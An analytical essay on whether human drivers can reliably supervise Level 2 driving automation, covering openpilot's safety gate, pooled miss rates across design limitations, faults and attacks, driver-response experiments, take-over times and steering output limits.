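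The gate checks the content of a message and the state of the pedals and cruise control, regardless of why the software sent the message. It applies the same limit to an excessive steering command whether the cause was a poorly trained network or a programming mistake. On this basis, comma.ai says that "none of openpilot's functional safety depends on the neural network", and it invites users to experiment with models, tuning and sensors as long as they leave the panda code and the driver monitoring alone. The current documentation, *Safety*, forbids anyone who publishes a modified version from weakening the driver monitoring or the checks on excessive actuation. If they change the safety code, it must still pass the full set of tests.

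Openpilot's design covers five of the six premises. All its commands pass through one device (premise 1), limits restrict the size of those commands and leave the driver time to react (premises 2 and 4), the driver is supposed to notice problems (premise 3), and the brake pedal is the override (premise 5). No principle in the design covers the driver's choice of the right response (premise 6). Pressing the brake gives the driver control, but the driver still has to decide how hard to brake and where to steer.

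comma.ai's claim about the neural network is narrower than it may sound. Functional safety covers malfunctions but not design limitations, so openpilot could satisfy the claim and still drift towards a van on a worn road. The company does acknowledge that safety as a whole involves more than functional safety, and its documentation calls driver alertness "necessary, but not sufficient". It also tells users that doing nothing is always a safe option in a Level 2 system. This is true only if the driver takes over. The panda can block a harmful command but cannot supply a missing one, and if the software stops steering in the middle of a bend, the car will leave its lane unless the driver turns the wheel.

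These documents show how a developer can reason, with some care, from outputs instead of causes. They do not claim that the safety model protects against attacks. A safety case that extended the model to attackers would have to justify that extension separately.

### A test for pooling the sources

No supervisor is perfect, so a realistic version of the argument has to allow for a miss rate, the share of unsafe outputs that the supervisor fails to correct in time. Even if each of the four premises (noticing, time, override and response) holds on 99% of occasions, independently of the others, the supervisor still misses nearly 4% of unsafe outputs.

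Let *r* be the rate at which a source produces unsafe outputs and *m* the miss rate for that source. By definition, an unsafe output that nobody corrects leads to harm, so the product of the two gives the rate of harm from that source. Adding up design limitations (1), functional faults (2) and attacks (3) gives the total:

harm rate = *r*₁*m*₁ + *r*₂*m*₂ + *r*₃*m*₃

A developer who believes that the cause is irrelevant will use one miss rate for everything. To calculate it, the developer divides all the missed outputs by all the unsafe outputs. This pooled miss rate, *M*, is an average in which each source counts according to its share of the outputs. It gives the correct harm rate for the period that it came from, simply because of how the developer calculated it. Trouble can start when the developer applies it to a later version of the car, whose sources produce unsafe outputs at new rates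 *r*′. The pooled figure then underestimates the harm rate by:

*r*₁′(*m*₁ − *M*) + *r*₂′(*m*₂ − *M*) + *r*₃′(*m*₃ − *M*)

If the three miss rates are equal, each bracket is zero and the pooled figure is right whatever the new rates are. The pooled figure is also right if each source still contributes the same share of the outputs, because the old average still applies. Otherwise, it is right only if the errors happen to cancel. Sources are therefore interchangeable, meaning that one argument and one miss rate can cover them all without changing the conclusion, if their miss rates are equal or for as long as their mix stays the same. The perfect supervisor of the six premises is a special case of equal miss rates, in which all three are zero.

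The following invented figures show what can happen otherwise. Outputs and harm are given per 1,000 hours of driving. Between the first and second versions of the car, the developer retrains the lane-finding network and cuts unsafe outputs from design limitations by 90%.

| Source | Miss rate | Outputs, first version | Harm, first version | Outputs, second version | Harm, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
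| Design limitations | 0.1% | 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 |
| Functional faults | 5% | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Attacks | 50% | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| All sources | | 101.01 | 0.155 | 11.01 | 0.065 |

The pooled miss rate for the first version is 0.155 divided by 101.01, or about 0.153%. Applying that rate to the second version's 11.01 unsafe outputs predicts a harm rate of about 0.017, but the true rate is 0.065, nearly four times as high. The retraining reduced harm by 58%, while the developer would report 89%. The pooled rate was low because almost all of the first version's unsafe outputs were lane drifts, which supervisors handled well, and the retraining removed most of those drifts. The share of harm caused by faults rose from about a third in the first version to about three quarters in the second.

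Ordinary testing would not easily reveal this. In 1,000 hours with the first version, the developer would see about a hundred design limitations, perhaps one fault and almost certainly no attack, since attacks occur once in 100,000 hours. Harm would occur about once in 6,500 hours, so probably not at all in a short trial, and the developer would have to estimate the miss rate from staged tests. If those tests used only design limitations, the developer would find a miss rate of 0.1% and could easily assume that it also applied to faults and attacks.

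A cautious developer might instead assume the worst miss rate for every source. That would never underestimate the harm as long as the 50% figure is right, but it would put the first version's harm rate at about 50 per 1,000 hours, more than 300 times the true figure. In this example, pooling therefore gives an estimate that is either misleading or too high for any trial to go ahead.

Miss rates can differ between sources even when the supervisor doesn't know the cause, partly because different sources can produce different kinds of output. Suppose that supervisors miss 0.05% of gentle drifts and 10% of sudden swerves, regardless of the cause. If one design limitation in 200 leads to a swerve and the rest lead to gentle drifts, the miss rate for design limitations is about 0.1%. If half of all faults lead to a swerve and the rest lead to gentle drifts, the miss rate for faults is about 5%.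 The argument is right that the cause makes no difference to how well the supervisor handles a particular swerve, but the two sources are still not interchangeable.

Drifts and swerves alone could not produce the 50% miss rate for attacks, because even a source that caused only swerves would have a miss rate of 10%. Attacks would also have to do something else, such as come at the worst moment or interfere with the override.

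### Why supervision can get worse as failures become rare

The example also assumed that each miss rate stays the same when the developer improves the software. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, give a reason to doubt this. They outline a safety case for human supervision of test vehicles on public roads, and say that a credible one should include three conditions:

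1. The supervisor must be alert and able to respond to a failure of the automation in a timely manner.
2. The supervisor must manage such failures adequately.
3. The failure profile of the automation must be compatible with effective human supervision.

The first condition roughly corresponds to the premises about noticing and time, and the second to those about the override and the right response. The third goes further than the six premises, because each premise concerns a single unsafe output, whereas a failure profile describes the whole pattern, including how often failures happen and what kinds they are. A supervisor might be able to correct any single drift and still be unable to supervise a car that drifts once a month.

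Koopman and Osyk treat the supervisor and the car as one combined system. Its total rate of observed failures includes the automation's failure rate multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor fails to mitigate those failures. For a single source, this is the same product as in the harm sum. Halving the automation's failure rate would halve this product only if the supervisor's rate stayed constant. But people respond nonlinearly to the failure rate, and a supervisor can find it harder to assure safety as the automation matures.

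They illustrate this with five levels of maturity. At the first, the car starts to leave the road every few seconds, and nobody should be testing it in public. At the second, it fails fairly often but otherwise works, so the supervisor expects another failure soon and stays alert. The main risks are then that the supervisor chooses a poor response or executes it badly and, eventually, that the supervisor tires.

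The third level, where failures are infrequent, is probably the most dangerous, because the supervisor may lose focus and respond late or wrongly, while the car still fails often enough for this to matter. At the fourth level, failures are very rare and the car detects most of them itself, so even a fairly disengaged driver may have enough warning to take over. At the fifth level, the car is believed to practically never fail, and the supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong. It is hard to know how well a person would do this, because they would almost never need to intervene.

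The curves that accompany this description use hypothetical data, so they show how a car could become more dangerous as its software improves, but not at what failure rate this would happen or how large the effect would be. The practical advice does not depend on their exact shape. Between the second and third levels, a company should probably train and check its supervisors more rigorously as the software improves, even though it may be tempted to relax supervision. It should also revisit the safety case periodically as the failure rate falls, because early evidence about supervisors may no longer apply.

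This effect links a car's different sources of unsafe outputs, because the same person watches for all of them and that person's attention depends on how often anything goes wrong. In the first version of the invented example, the supervisor deals with an unsafe output about every ten hours. In the second, it is about every 91 hours, or more than two working weeks of driving. Suppose the supervisor becomes less attentive as a result, so that the miss rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5% for design limitations and from 5% to 10% for faults, but stays at 50% for attacks. The harm would then be 0.05 from design limitations, 0.1 from faults and 0.005 from attacks. The total would be 0.155, the same as before the developer retrained the network.

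In this example, the camera fails as often as before and the car swerves just as sharply, but the harm from faults has doubled because worn lane paint no longer keeps the supervisor alert. The supervisor's chance of correcting for a failed camera can therefore depend on how well the software reads lane markings, even though the two problems have different causes and come under different standards. Fixing a design limitation removes the harm it caused directly, but may increase the harm from every other problem that the same supervisor has to correct. The fix makes the car safer overall only if it removes more harm than it adds.

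This means that a developer can't keep using an old miss rate for faults after a major improvement elsewhere, though it is no reason to leave defects in the software. Separate evidence for each source of failure helps only if the supervisors in the tests encounter failures about as rarely as they will on the road. A safety driver who has corrected ten lane drifts on a test track that morning is likely to correct an eleventh, caused by a failed camera, faster than one who has had nothing to do for two weeks.

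The same applies to openpilot's claim about changing the neural network. Installing a better driving model does not change the panda's limits or the brake pedal. But the new model will fail less often, or in different situations, and the driver may watch the road less closely, so the miss rate can rise even though the gate remains functionally safe.

Koopman and Osyk wrote about test vehicles, but suggest a similar approach could apply to highly capable semi-autonomous production cars. A company that runs a trial can respond to a falling failure rate with shorter shifts or extra training, but a carmaker can hardly do this with its customers. Koopman also warns that manufacturers of Level 2 cars can have a strong incentive to blur the line between supervised and driverless systems. Drivers who overestimate the automation may not realise that they need to keep watching. Their miss rates for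 faults, design limitations and attacks could then all rise without any change to the software.

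## Whether the supervisor notices in time

To notice that something is wrong, the supervisor has to look at the road, see the conflict, and conclude that the car will not deal with it.

In an ordinary car, a driver who sees a stationary lorry ahead knows that nobody else will brake. In a supervised car, the software usually brakes, so a supervisor who sees the lorry and does nothing may be reasonably, but this time wrongly, expecting the software to brake as it did for every previous lorry.

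A supervisor who expects the car to brake needs time to check whether it does. Suppose the car normally starts braking four seconds before it would reach a stationary lorry, and the supervisor needs three seconds to take over and steer round it. Until the four-second mark, the car behaves the same whether or not it has detected the lorry. A supervisor who waits for it to brake then has one second to decide that it is late. If the developer gains confidence in the software and lets the car brake half a second later, the supervisor has only half a second to decide.

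### Drivers who watched and still crashed

The clearest evidence comes from three test-track experiments at Volvo Cars with 106 drivers, reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). After 30 minutes of highly reliable automation, the vehicle in front changed lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained what the system could not do, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

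*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) analysed the same 76 drivers in more detail. A safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automation and did not react to the object. Sixty of the participants had received classroom training and the other 16 written instructions. Both included objects in the lane as an example of a situation in which the driver would need to act. The object came into view when it was about 11 seconds away, disappeared behind the lead vehicle at about 8 seconds, and reappeared at 60 metres, or about 3 seconds. The car did not brake or give a warning.

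The drivers who crashed generally responded later at every stage, and some never touched the wheel. Almost all (95%) said afterwards they had expected the automation to act. About three quarters said they had not realised they needed to act, or had realised it too late.

Pipkorn and colleagues also used the video to time separately the first sign of surprise, the first hand on the wheel and the first steering movement. The stationary car surprised drivers earlier than the bag did, but they reached for the wheel and steered at about the same time in both cases, as one would expect if they were waiting for the car to act.

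Drivers crashed into the car about as often as into the garbage bag, so the crashes probably can't be explained by drivers deciding that a bag was hardly worth swerving for. The finding that only drivers with high trust in the automation crashed is less reliable, because participants rated their trust after the event, and someone who has just hit an object may explain the crash by saying that they trusted the system.

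The 28% miss rate applies to one kind of unsafe output, in which the automation unexpectedly fails, after half an hour, to respond to an object in the lane. With 76 drivers, the true rate for similar people could plausibly be between about 19% and 39%. The figure does not carry over to safety drivers or to gentler drifts, but it does show how much can go wrong between seeing a conflict and acting on it. Suppose supervisors look at the road 95% of the time, always see the conflict when they look, and respond correctly in 72% of those cases, as on the test track. They would miss about 32% of conflicts. A perfect monitor that made them look all the time would only reduce this to 28%.

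*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, supports the same conclusion. With the automation on, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and came closer to a collision. There was no comparable pattern in when they first looked at a hazard, apart from one exception for a pedestrian, which its authors suspect was due to chance.

### Signs that come late

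An attentive supervisor can see an object that the automation has missed, but sometimes the first visible sign of a problem is the dangerous movement itself. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) put 32 drivers in a simulated car that steered itself along a country road for 8.7 kilometres without a mistake, then reached a bend that was too tight for its speed. To prevent violent steering, UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering systems, limited how much sideways acceleration the automation could apply. This design limitation made the car run wide towards an oncoming vehicle.

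Of the 32 drivers in the simulator, 31 crossed the centre line in the bend and spent an average of 1.91 seconds in the oncoming lane. The other driver, who had little confidence in such systems, steered through the bend by hand. The warning came about a third of a second after the car crossed the line, when the drivers already knew it had crossed. In the researchers' test drives with Volkswagen's Travel Assist and Tesla's Autopilot, the warning had also appeared only after the car crossed the line. Half of the simulator drivers had experience of driver assistance and had read an information sheet about its limits, but they did no better than the rest.

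Whether these 31 drivers "missed" the unsafe output depends on what counts as harm. The miss rate was 100% if harm means leaving the lane, but if it means a collision, the drivers still had some margin, because the oncoming vehicle was about 2.75 seconds away when they crossed the line. A safety case has to define the point of harm before anyone counts misses, or two competent testers could report very different rates for the same drive.

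Paula and colleagues conclude that people are generally unsuited to monitoring such a system if they have to compare the car's path with the road themselves. One bend is too little evidence for such a general conclusion. The car gave almost no sign of trouble before it reached the line, so drivers could only have stayed in their lane by anticipating the problem, as the distrustful driver in effect did. The experiment does show that attention is not enough when the first sign comes this late.

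### Drivers who expect a failure

The newest experiment, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tests nearly the opposite situation. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people aged 23 to 36, from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology, to overtake slower traffic on a simulated two-way road. Participants wore a virtual reality headset and controlled only the steering, while the car held 50 km/h. In each of eight automated runs, the automation silently steered towards a motorcycle as if it had not detected the rider.

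In half of these runs, the driver and the automation steered together, each applying force to the same wheel. In the other half, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel firmly enough to take over. When the automation steered alone, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations later and came closer to the motorcycle, as measured by time to collision. George and colleagues suggest that shared steering keeps people engaged. It probably does, but they detected the driver's response differently in each mode, so part of the difference in reaction time may come from the measurement.

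The participants knew that the automation might cause a collision, and they experienced a failure in every automated run, each of which lasted less than two minutes. A customer driver might go for months without one. The experiment is useful for comparing ways of sharing control, but it provides little evidence of how often a supervisor would miss a rare failure. George and colleagues did not design it to evaluate collision avoidance, and they present their results as preliminary.

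In the same study, drivers who reacted later tended to report a stronger sense of control over the car, contrary to what the researchers had predicted. The reason is unclear, but a survey in which safety drivers say they feel fully in control gives a developer little evidence for its safety case that they would react in time.

### Warnings that mislead

In a second test by Paula and colleagues, the simulated car braked hard for a vehicle that was not in its way, while a truck followed behind. The driver had to press the accelerator to prevent a rear-end collision. Only seven of the 32 drivers did so before the car stopped. Of the others, nine did not move their foot, nine rested it on the accelerator without pressing, and seven braked.

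Most of these drivers noticed that something was happening. A collision warning sounded and appeared on the display, and 26 of the 32 said that it alerted them. But both the warning and the braking were false, so to respond correctly, drivers had to conclude that the car was wrong about the obstacle and the need to stop. Some may have obeyed the warning, and others may have found it unnatural to accelerate in an emergency. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it had no comparison group without the warning.

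False alarms can also affect later drives. Tesla owners quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describe sudden braking on empty roads and prompts to hold the wheel when they were already holding it. One stopped using the feature for about a month after it braked from 80 to 40 miles per hour. These individual accounts can't show how common such events are, but they suggest that the same false alarm could either make an owner more suspicious of the car or lead the owner to ignore its warnings.

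### What each source looks like from the driver's seat

The experiments mostly staged design limitations, or outputs that either a design limitation or a fault could produce. For many faults and all attacks, we have to infer what the supervisor would perceive.

| Unsafe output | Possible source | First sign for the supervisor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car does not brake for an object | Design limitation | The object; the car moves normally | Test track: Victor and colleagues |
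| Car runs wide in a bend | Design limitation | The car nears the centre line | Simulator: Paula and colleagues |
| Car brakes for no reason | Design limitation or fault | Sudden braking and a false warning | Simulator: Paula and colleagues |
| Car steers towards a motorcycle | Design limitation or fault | A turning wheel and a change of path | Simulator: George and colleagues |
| Steering motor jerks after an electrical failure | Fault | A jolt through the wheel and seat | Inference |
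| Car steers by a frozen camera image | Fault | Nothing until the road changes | Inference |
| Altered data hides a van from the software | Attack | The van; the car moves normally | Inference |
| Car drifts while a forged message reports normal operation | Attack | The drift, with a reassuring display | Inference |

An abrupt fault is probably the easiest to notice, since the supervisor can feel it even while looking elsewhere, but the sudden movement may leave little time to correct it. A frozen camera image is also a fault, but to the supervisor it looks more like a missed object. A safety case therefore shouldn't assume that supervisors will feel every fault or that they can't feel design limitations. The developer needs to know what each unsafe output looks and feels like.

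Sorting the outputs by type would account for most of these differences, but not for the forged message in the last row, which could delay the response to an otherwise ordinary drift.

The cause of an error can also matter because of what the supervisor expects. A safety driver who has corrected a dozen drifts on worn roads will be suspicious whenever the paint looks faint. If a failed camera then causes the same drift on freshly painted tarmac, the driver has less reason to be suspicious and may wait longer for the car to correct itself, which could raise the chance of a miss. This is an inference from the experiments on trust and expectation, none of which kept the output constant while changing its cause. A developer could test it by staging identical drifts on worn and fresh paint, with and without a warning, and giving each driver only one drift.

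Developers can tell supervisors about a known design limitation, which they can't do for a fault that nobody has found. Koopman argues that this only works if the limitation is obvious. A driver can manage a car that never responds to traffic lights, because the driver knows they always have to stop it themselves, but a car that stops at most lights is arguably more dangerous. The test-track results suggest that telling drivers about even a clear limitation may not be enough. The drivers knew that the system might not handle an object in the lane, but many still expected it to when one appeared.

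### Safety drivers and their limits

In 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself struck and killed a pedestrian crossing a street in Tempe, Arizona. According to *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring*, the backup driver behind the wheel was distracted, watching television on her phone.

The supervisor in the crash did not look, so the crash doesn't show whether an attentive driver would have seen the pedestrian in time, or would have waited for the car to brake. Nor can one crash give a miss rate. But it does show that the presence of a person in the driver's seat, even one whose job is to watch the software, is not evidence of supervision. If a developer knows that its software handles pedestrians poorly away from crossings, and names the safety driver as the remedy, the safety case needs evidence that the driver is watching when such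 a pedestrian might appear. A training certificate and a rule against phones would not provide that evidence.

The following year, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, a group of developers, published guidance on selecting and training such drivers. *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019) covers the testing of Level 4 and 5 prototypes on public roads and does not apply to Level 2 systems. Candidates should have held a licence for at least three years, with no serious moving violation in the last three, and should pass a driving assessment, a drug test and a criminal background check. They train in a classroom and on a closed course before they supervise a prototype in traffic. The training includes evasive manoeuvres, the weaknesses of each sensor, and ways to recognise when their own attention is slipping.

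The consortium also looks for test drivers who are interested in new technology without being "naively confident" in it, and who expect the system to fail. This fits the test-track finding that drivers with low trust avoided the object. But a recruiter can't tell from an interview how much a candidate will trust the car after a month of uneventful driving. Unannounced tests on a closed course, long after the initial training, would give better evidence.

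The guidance recommends times for rest and active supervision, based on developers' experience and research on human limits. Shift limits are a sensible protection against fatigue, but fatigue is only part of the problem. Drivers in Victor and colleagues' study crashed after half an hour. Even a well-rested safety driver still trusts the system because it worked without fault the day before.

The consortium recommends at least two people on board during early testing, so that the driver can concentrate on safety while the crew also keeps track of the systems and surroundings. They should divide the work clearly, but either may raise a concern. A second person helps less if both miss the same unsafe outputs, which could happen because both have watched the car drive well all morning and may expect it to continue. If each misses 5% of unsafe outputs independently, the pair misses only 0.25%,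 but if a shared mistaken expectation makes both miss the same four in every hundred, the pair misses at least 4%.

The second person would add more if they had different information. With a screen showing what the software has detected, they could see at once that the lorry ahead is missing, without waiting to see whether the car brakes. This would address the hardest part of noticing. The screen would not help if the software had detected the lorry but a later fault blocked the braking command, or if an attacker had falsified the display. The second person would also have to warn the driver, who would still have to act.

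Trained operators can supervise automated driving well. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports 6.1 million miles of automated driving with trained operators around Phoenix in 2019, and 65,000 miles without anyone behind the wheel. There were 18 actual collisions or minor contacts in total. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the software had kept control each time an operator took over, and predicted another 29 contacts, or about one prevented contact for every 210,000 miles. None of the 47 events, actual or simulated, would be expected to cause severe or life-threatening injuries.

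These are the company's own figures, and the 29 prevented contacts depend on its simulations of how other road users would have behaved. The figures also can't provide a miss rate. Dividing 18 by 47 would be wrong because in 14 of the 18 actual contacts another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, which an override could seldom have prevented. The company sorts the events by type of collision, so the figures do not show whether operators handled faults as well as design limitations.

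Safety drivers may outperform customers partly because they can intervene on a mere suspicion, without first concluding that the car will fail. In more than 99.9% of cases in which automated driving ended, the simulation predicted no contact. Most of these cases were routine, but Waymo says that operators also took over as a precaution. An unnecessary intervention does a test company little harm, and the company can work out later what the software would have done. A customer who bought the system for comfort has less reason to intervene early, and may stop using it if they have to do so often.

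### Checking that the driver is ready

Customer drivers have no employer to select them or check their shifts, so the car has to monitor them. Many rules have focused on whether the driver's hands are on the wheel. According to Pipkorn and colleagues, European rules at the time of their study allowed a driver to let go of the wheel for 15 seconds before a visual warning and 30 seconds before an audible one. Most American states did not specifically ban hands-off driving. Investigations by the US National Transportation Safety Board between 2017 and 2019 found long hands-off periods in crashes involving supervised automation.

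The benefit of holding the wheel is less clear. On the test track, 30 of the 76 drivers had to keep their hands on it and 46 did not, and Pipkorn and colleagues found no difference in how the two groups responded. But in the simulated bend, 29 of the 31 drivers who crossed the line had their hands on or between their knees, and drivers took an average of 0.44 seconds from first moving a hand to start steering. These results are compatible because drivers in the bend knew at once that they had to steer, so the position of their hands mattered. On the test track, drivers were delayed mainly by not realising that they had to act, and holding the wheel can't shorten that delay. A requirement to hold the wheel therefore probably helps most with sudden drifts and least with missed objects.

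A camera that monitors the driver's eyes covers more of the problem. Victor and colleagues' reminders kept drivers looking at the road, although a researcher watched the video and triggered them by hand. A follow-up analysis, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, linked three patterns during the first 30 minutes to a higher risk of crashing: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to reminders, and staring at the centre of the road for an unusually large share of the time. The first pattern was the most common, and appeared in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

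A simple monitor would probably misclassify the drivers who stared as excellent supervisors. According to *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, minds tend to wander when driving is monotonous, as it often is under supervised automation. A monitor could also use the other patterns, for instance by treating slow responses to reminders as a separate warning. These experiments did not test whether such a monitor would have prevented the crashes.

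When investigators blame a crash on inattention, Koopman suggests asking whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then reduced the risk. He wants a car to drive more cautiously while it tries to regain the driver's attention, and to stop in a suitable place if the driver does not respond. This is better than a warning alone because it leaves more time to deal with whatever goes wrong next. But it only works if the monitor correctly detects inattention. Koopman notes that drivers have worn sunglasses to block eye tracking, and have held a phone above the steering wheel so that they seem to be watching the road.

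The roles can also be reversed. De Winter, of Delft University of Technology, thinks people are likely to be inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation, and has investigated a system in which the human drives and the computer takes over only when an eye tracker detects distraction. The car does not signal when the backup is active, which might stop drivers from relying on it. The driver does not have to predict whether the automation will brake for the lorry, because braking is already the driver's job.

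## Whether output limits leave enough time to react

A supervisor who notices a problem still has to decide what to do, move a hand or foot, and bring the car back under control before it hits something. The fourth premise of the argument holds only if there is time for all of this:

time to hazard > time to notice + time to decide + time to move + time to correct the car's path

An output limit works on the left side, by restricting how quickly a wrong command can move the car.

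Experiments on reaction time cover only part of the right side, because they usually stop timing when the driver first brakes or turns the wheel. The last term can be large. Suppose the drifting car accelerates sideways at a constant rate, and the driver then steers back with an equal and opposite acceleration. The car already has some sideways speed when the driver starts to steer, so it drifts as far again before the sideways movement stops. A driver who starts to steer when the car is half a metre off course will end up a metre off course.

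### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of people taking over from automation at Level 2 or higher. Take-over time ran from a warning or critical event to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The studies gave 520 average times for different groups and conditions, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45. The mean was 2.14 seconds (standard deviation 1.17) for Level 2 alone, and 2.40 seconds (1.08) where the car gave no request to take over.

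These standard deviations describe how the averages differ between experiments, but individual drivers also vary. If individual times followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a mean of 2.14 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, more than a quarter of drivers would need over 2.5 seconds and one in a hundred would need at least about 5.5 seconds. The averages also leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that collision risk depends on the outliers and that their analysis can't show how much time is safe.

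Drivers may also be faster than these averages suggest, because people take longer to respond when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues summarise, drivers with three seconds available took 1.14 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds took 3.04. A violent swerve might therefore get a quicker response than a gentle drift. But practice also helped drivers respond about a second sooner the second time they had to take over. Most of the studies tested the same people in several conditions, so their averages may understate how long a customer would take to respond to a first failure.

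Warnings also shorten response times, though estimates of the reduction vary widely. Zhang and colleagues found an average reduction of 0.58 seconds, while *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3, reports a reduction of 64.7%. A car can't warn the driver about a mistake it doesn't detect.

All the drivers in Zhang and colleagues' analysis had their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Drivers who are holding the wheel can probably steer sooner. *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018), a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, cites research in which a disengaged driver started to steer about 0.7 seconds after a sound or vibration warned of a lane departure. Such warnings are meant for people who are doing the steering, so the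 drivers presumably had their hands on the wheel. Becker and colleagues also cite studies in which drivers took around ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

Drivers can brake quickly when they have little to decide. In one experiment in the meta-analysis, drivers of an automated car had to brake when they saw a red stop sign, and took 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Choosing between braking and steering round an obstacle is harder.

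### Where the 2.5 seconds comes from

Simulations of driver assistance often use a reaction time of 2.5 seconds. For example, *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) treats it as the average for both braking and steering.

The 2.5-second figure comes from road design, where engineers use it to work out how far ahead a driver must be able to see to stop. Corada's *Characteristics of Emerging Road and Trail Users and Their Safety* traces it to the design manual of AASHTO, the association of American state highway officials. The manual cites a study by Johansson and Rumar of 321 drivers who expected to brake. They took 0.66 seconds on average to react, but about 10% took 1.5 seconds or longer. Drivers who did not expect to brake needed about another second. From this and other research, AASHTO concluded that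 2.5 seconds would exceed the reaction time of at least 90% of drivers.

The road designers' 2.5 seconds is a deliberately cautious value for people who are driving themselves. Typical times are shorter. FHWA, the US Federal Highway Administration, gives a normal range of about 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, and the experiments in *Driver Perception–Brake Response in Stopping Sight Distance Situations* found a mean of about 1.1 seconds for an unexpected object. TxDOT's *Stopping Sight Distance*, part of the Texas road design manual, still uses 2.5 seconds. *Revisiting the Design Parameters Related to Stopping Sight Distance* (Megat Johari, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the current design values as conservative and based on data from the late 1990s.

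The figure also covers only part of a supervisor's task. Teaching material from the University of Idaho defines brake reaction time as the time from when the driver recognises the hazard to when they apply the brakes. It does not allow for a supervisor who recognises the hazard but waits for the software to act, as many drivers did in the Volvo experiments.

| Situation | First response | Time |
|---|---|---|
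| Driving manually, expecting to brake (Johansson and Rumar) | Braking | Mean 0.66 s; about 10% took 1.5 s or more |
| Driving manually, unexpected object | Braking | Mean about 1.1 s |
| Disengaged driver, lane departure warning (Becker and colleagues) | Steering, hands probably on the wheel | About 0.7 s |
| Automated driving, red stop sign (Zhang and colleagues) | Braking | Mean 0.87 s |
| Level 2, hands off (Zhang and colleagues) | Braking, steering or button | Mean 2.14 s |
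| Automated driving without a request, hands off (Zhang and colleagues) | Braking, steering or button | Mean 2.40 s |

The 2.5 seconds that Chen and colleagues assume happens to be close to the average for a hands-off driver who gets no request to take over, so it is not unreasonable as an average. But a safety case can't treat 2.5 seconds as a cautious figure, as road designers do, because many hands-off drivers would be slower.

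According to AASHTO's *A Policy on Geometric Design of Highways and Streets* (2019), the distance needed for stopping is usually enough for reasonably competent and alert drivers in ordinary circumstances. Where information is hard to perceive or the driver has to do something unusual, the manual allows more time, with 3.0 to 9.1 seconds before the manoeuvre starts. If the driver has to change speed, path or direction, it adds 3.5 to 4.5 seconds for the manoeuvre itself. These values are for places such as toll plazas and complicated junctions, but an unannounced automation failure presents similar difficulties.

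### What the limits allow

Output limits can restrict torque, acceleration or jerk. A torque limit caps how hard the steering motor turns the wheel. Its effect depends on speed, because the same wheel angle produces roughly nine times as much sideways acceleration at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) as at 10. An acceleration limit caps how quickly the car gains speed in any direction, and a jerk limit caps how quickly that acceleration changes.

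Like openpilot's gate, these limits apply whatever the source of the command. If the software requests a sideways acceleration of 8 m/s² and the limit is 3 m/s², the limiter reduces the request to 3 m/s². This only works if the command passes through the limiter and the limiter functions correctly. Becker and colleagues list seven possible malfunctions in the calculation of a steering limit, all of which could lead to a hazard.

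Under ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2014), or ISO 11270, lane keeping assistance must not cause sideways acceleration above 3 m/s², and sideways jerk, averaged over half a second, should not exceed 5 m/s³. The corresponding standard for adaptive cruise control is ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), or ISO 15622. *Robustness analysis of car-following models for full speed range ACC systems* (2019) reports that this standard limits deceleration to 5 m/s² at low speed and 3.5 m/s² at high speed, and acceleration to 4 m/s² at low speed and 2 m/s² at high speed. According to *Stress Testing Method for Scenario Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020), average jerk during braking may reach 5 m/s³ below 5 m/s, but only 2.5 m/s³ above 20 m/s.

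Openpilot's documentation, *Safety*, states that the system observes both standards, and that under the sideways limits, maximum actuation takes 0.9 seconds to move the car 1 metre off course. A car 1.85 metres wide in the middle of a 3.65-metre lane has 0.9 metres to spare on each side, so moving 1 metre sideways puts its wheels at or just over the line.

A car that starts with no sideways speed and has a constant sideways acceleration *a* moves a distance *d* = ½*at*² in time *t*. At 3 m/s², it moves 1 metre in about 0.82 seconds. The jerk limit makes this take slightly longer. Because that limit applies to a half-second average, the acceleration could jump to 2.5 m/s² at once and then to 3 m/s² half a second later, and the car would take 0.88 seconds. This rounds to openpilot's figure, although the documentation does not show how comma.ai calculated it.

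Hardly any of the drivers in the table would respond within 0.9 seconds unless they had their hands on the wheel or were expecting to brake. If the wrong command continued at 3 m/s², the car would move sideways about 0.7 metres in 0.7 seconds, 1.9 metres in 1.14 seconds and 6.9 metres in 2.14 seconds. After 2.5 seconds, it would be 9.4 metres off course, or more than two lanes away, and the driver would still have to stop the sideways movement. Most drifts are much gentler than the limit allows, but the limit does not rule out these worst cases.

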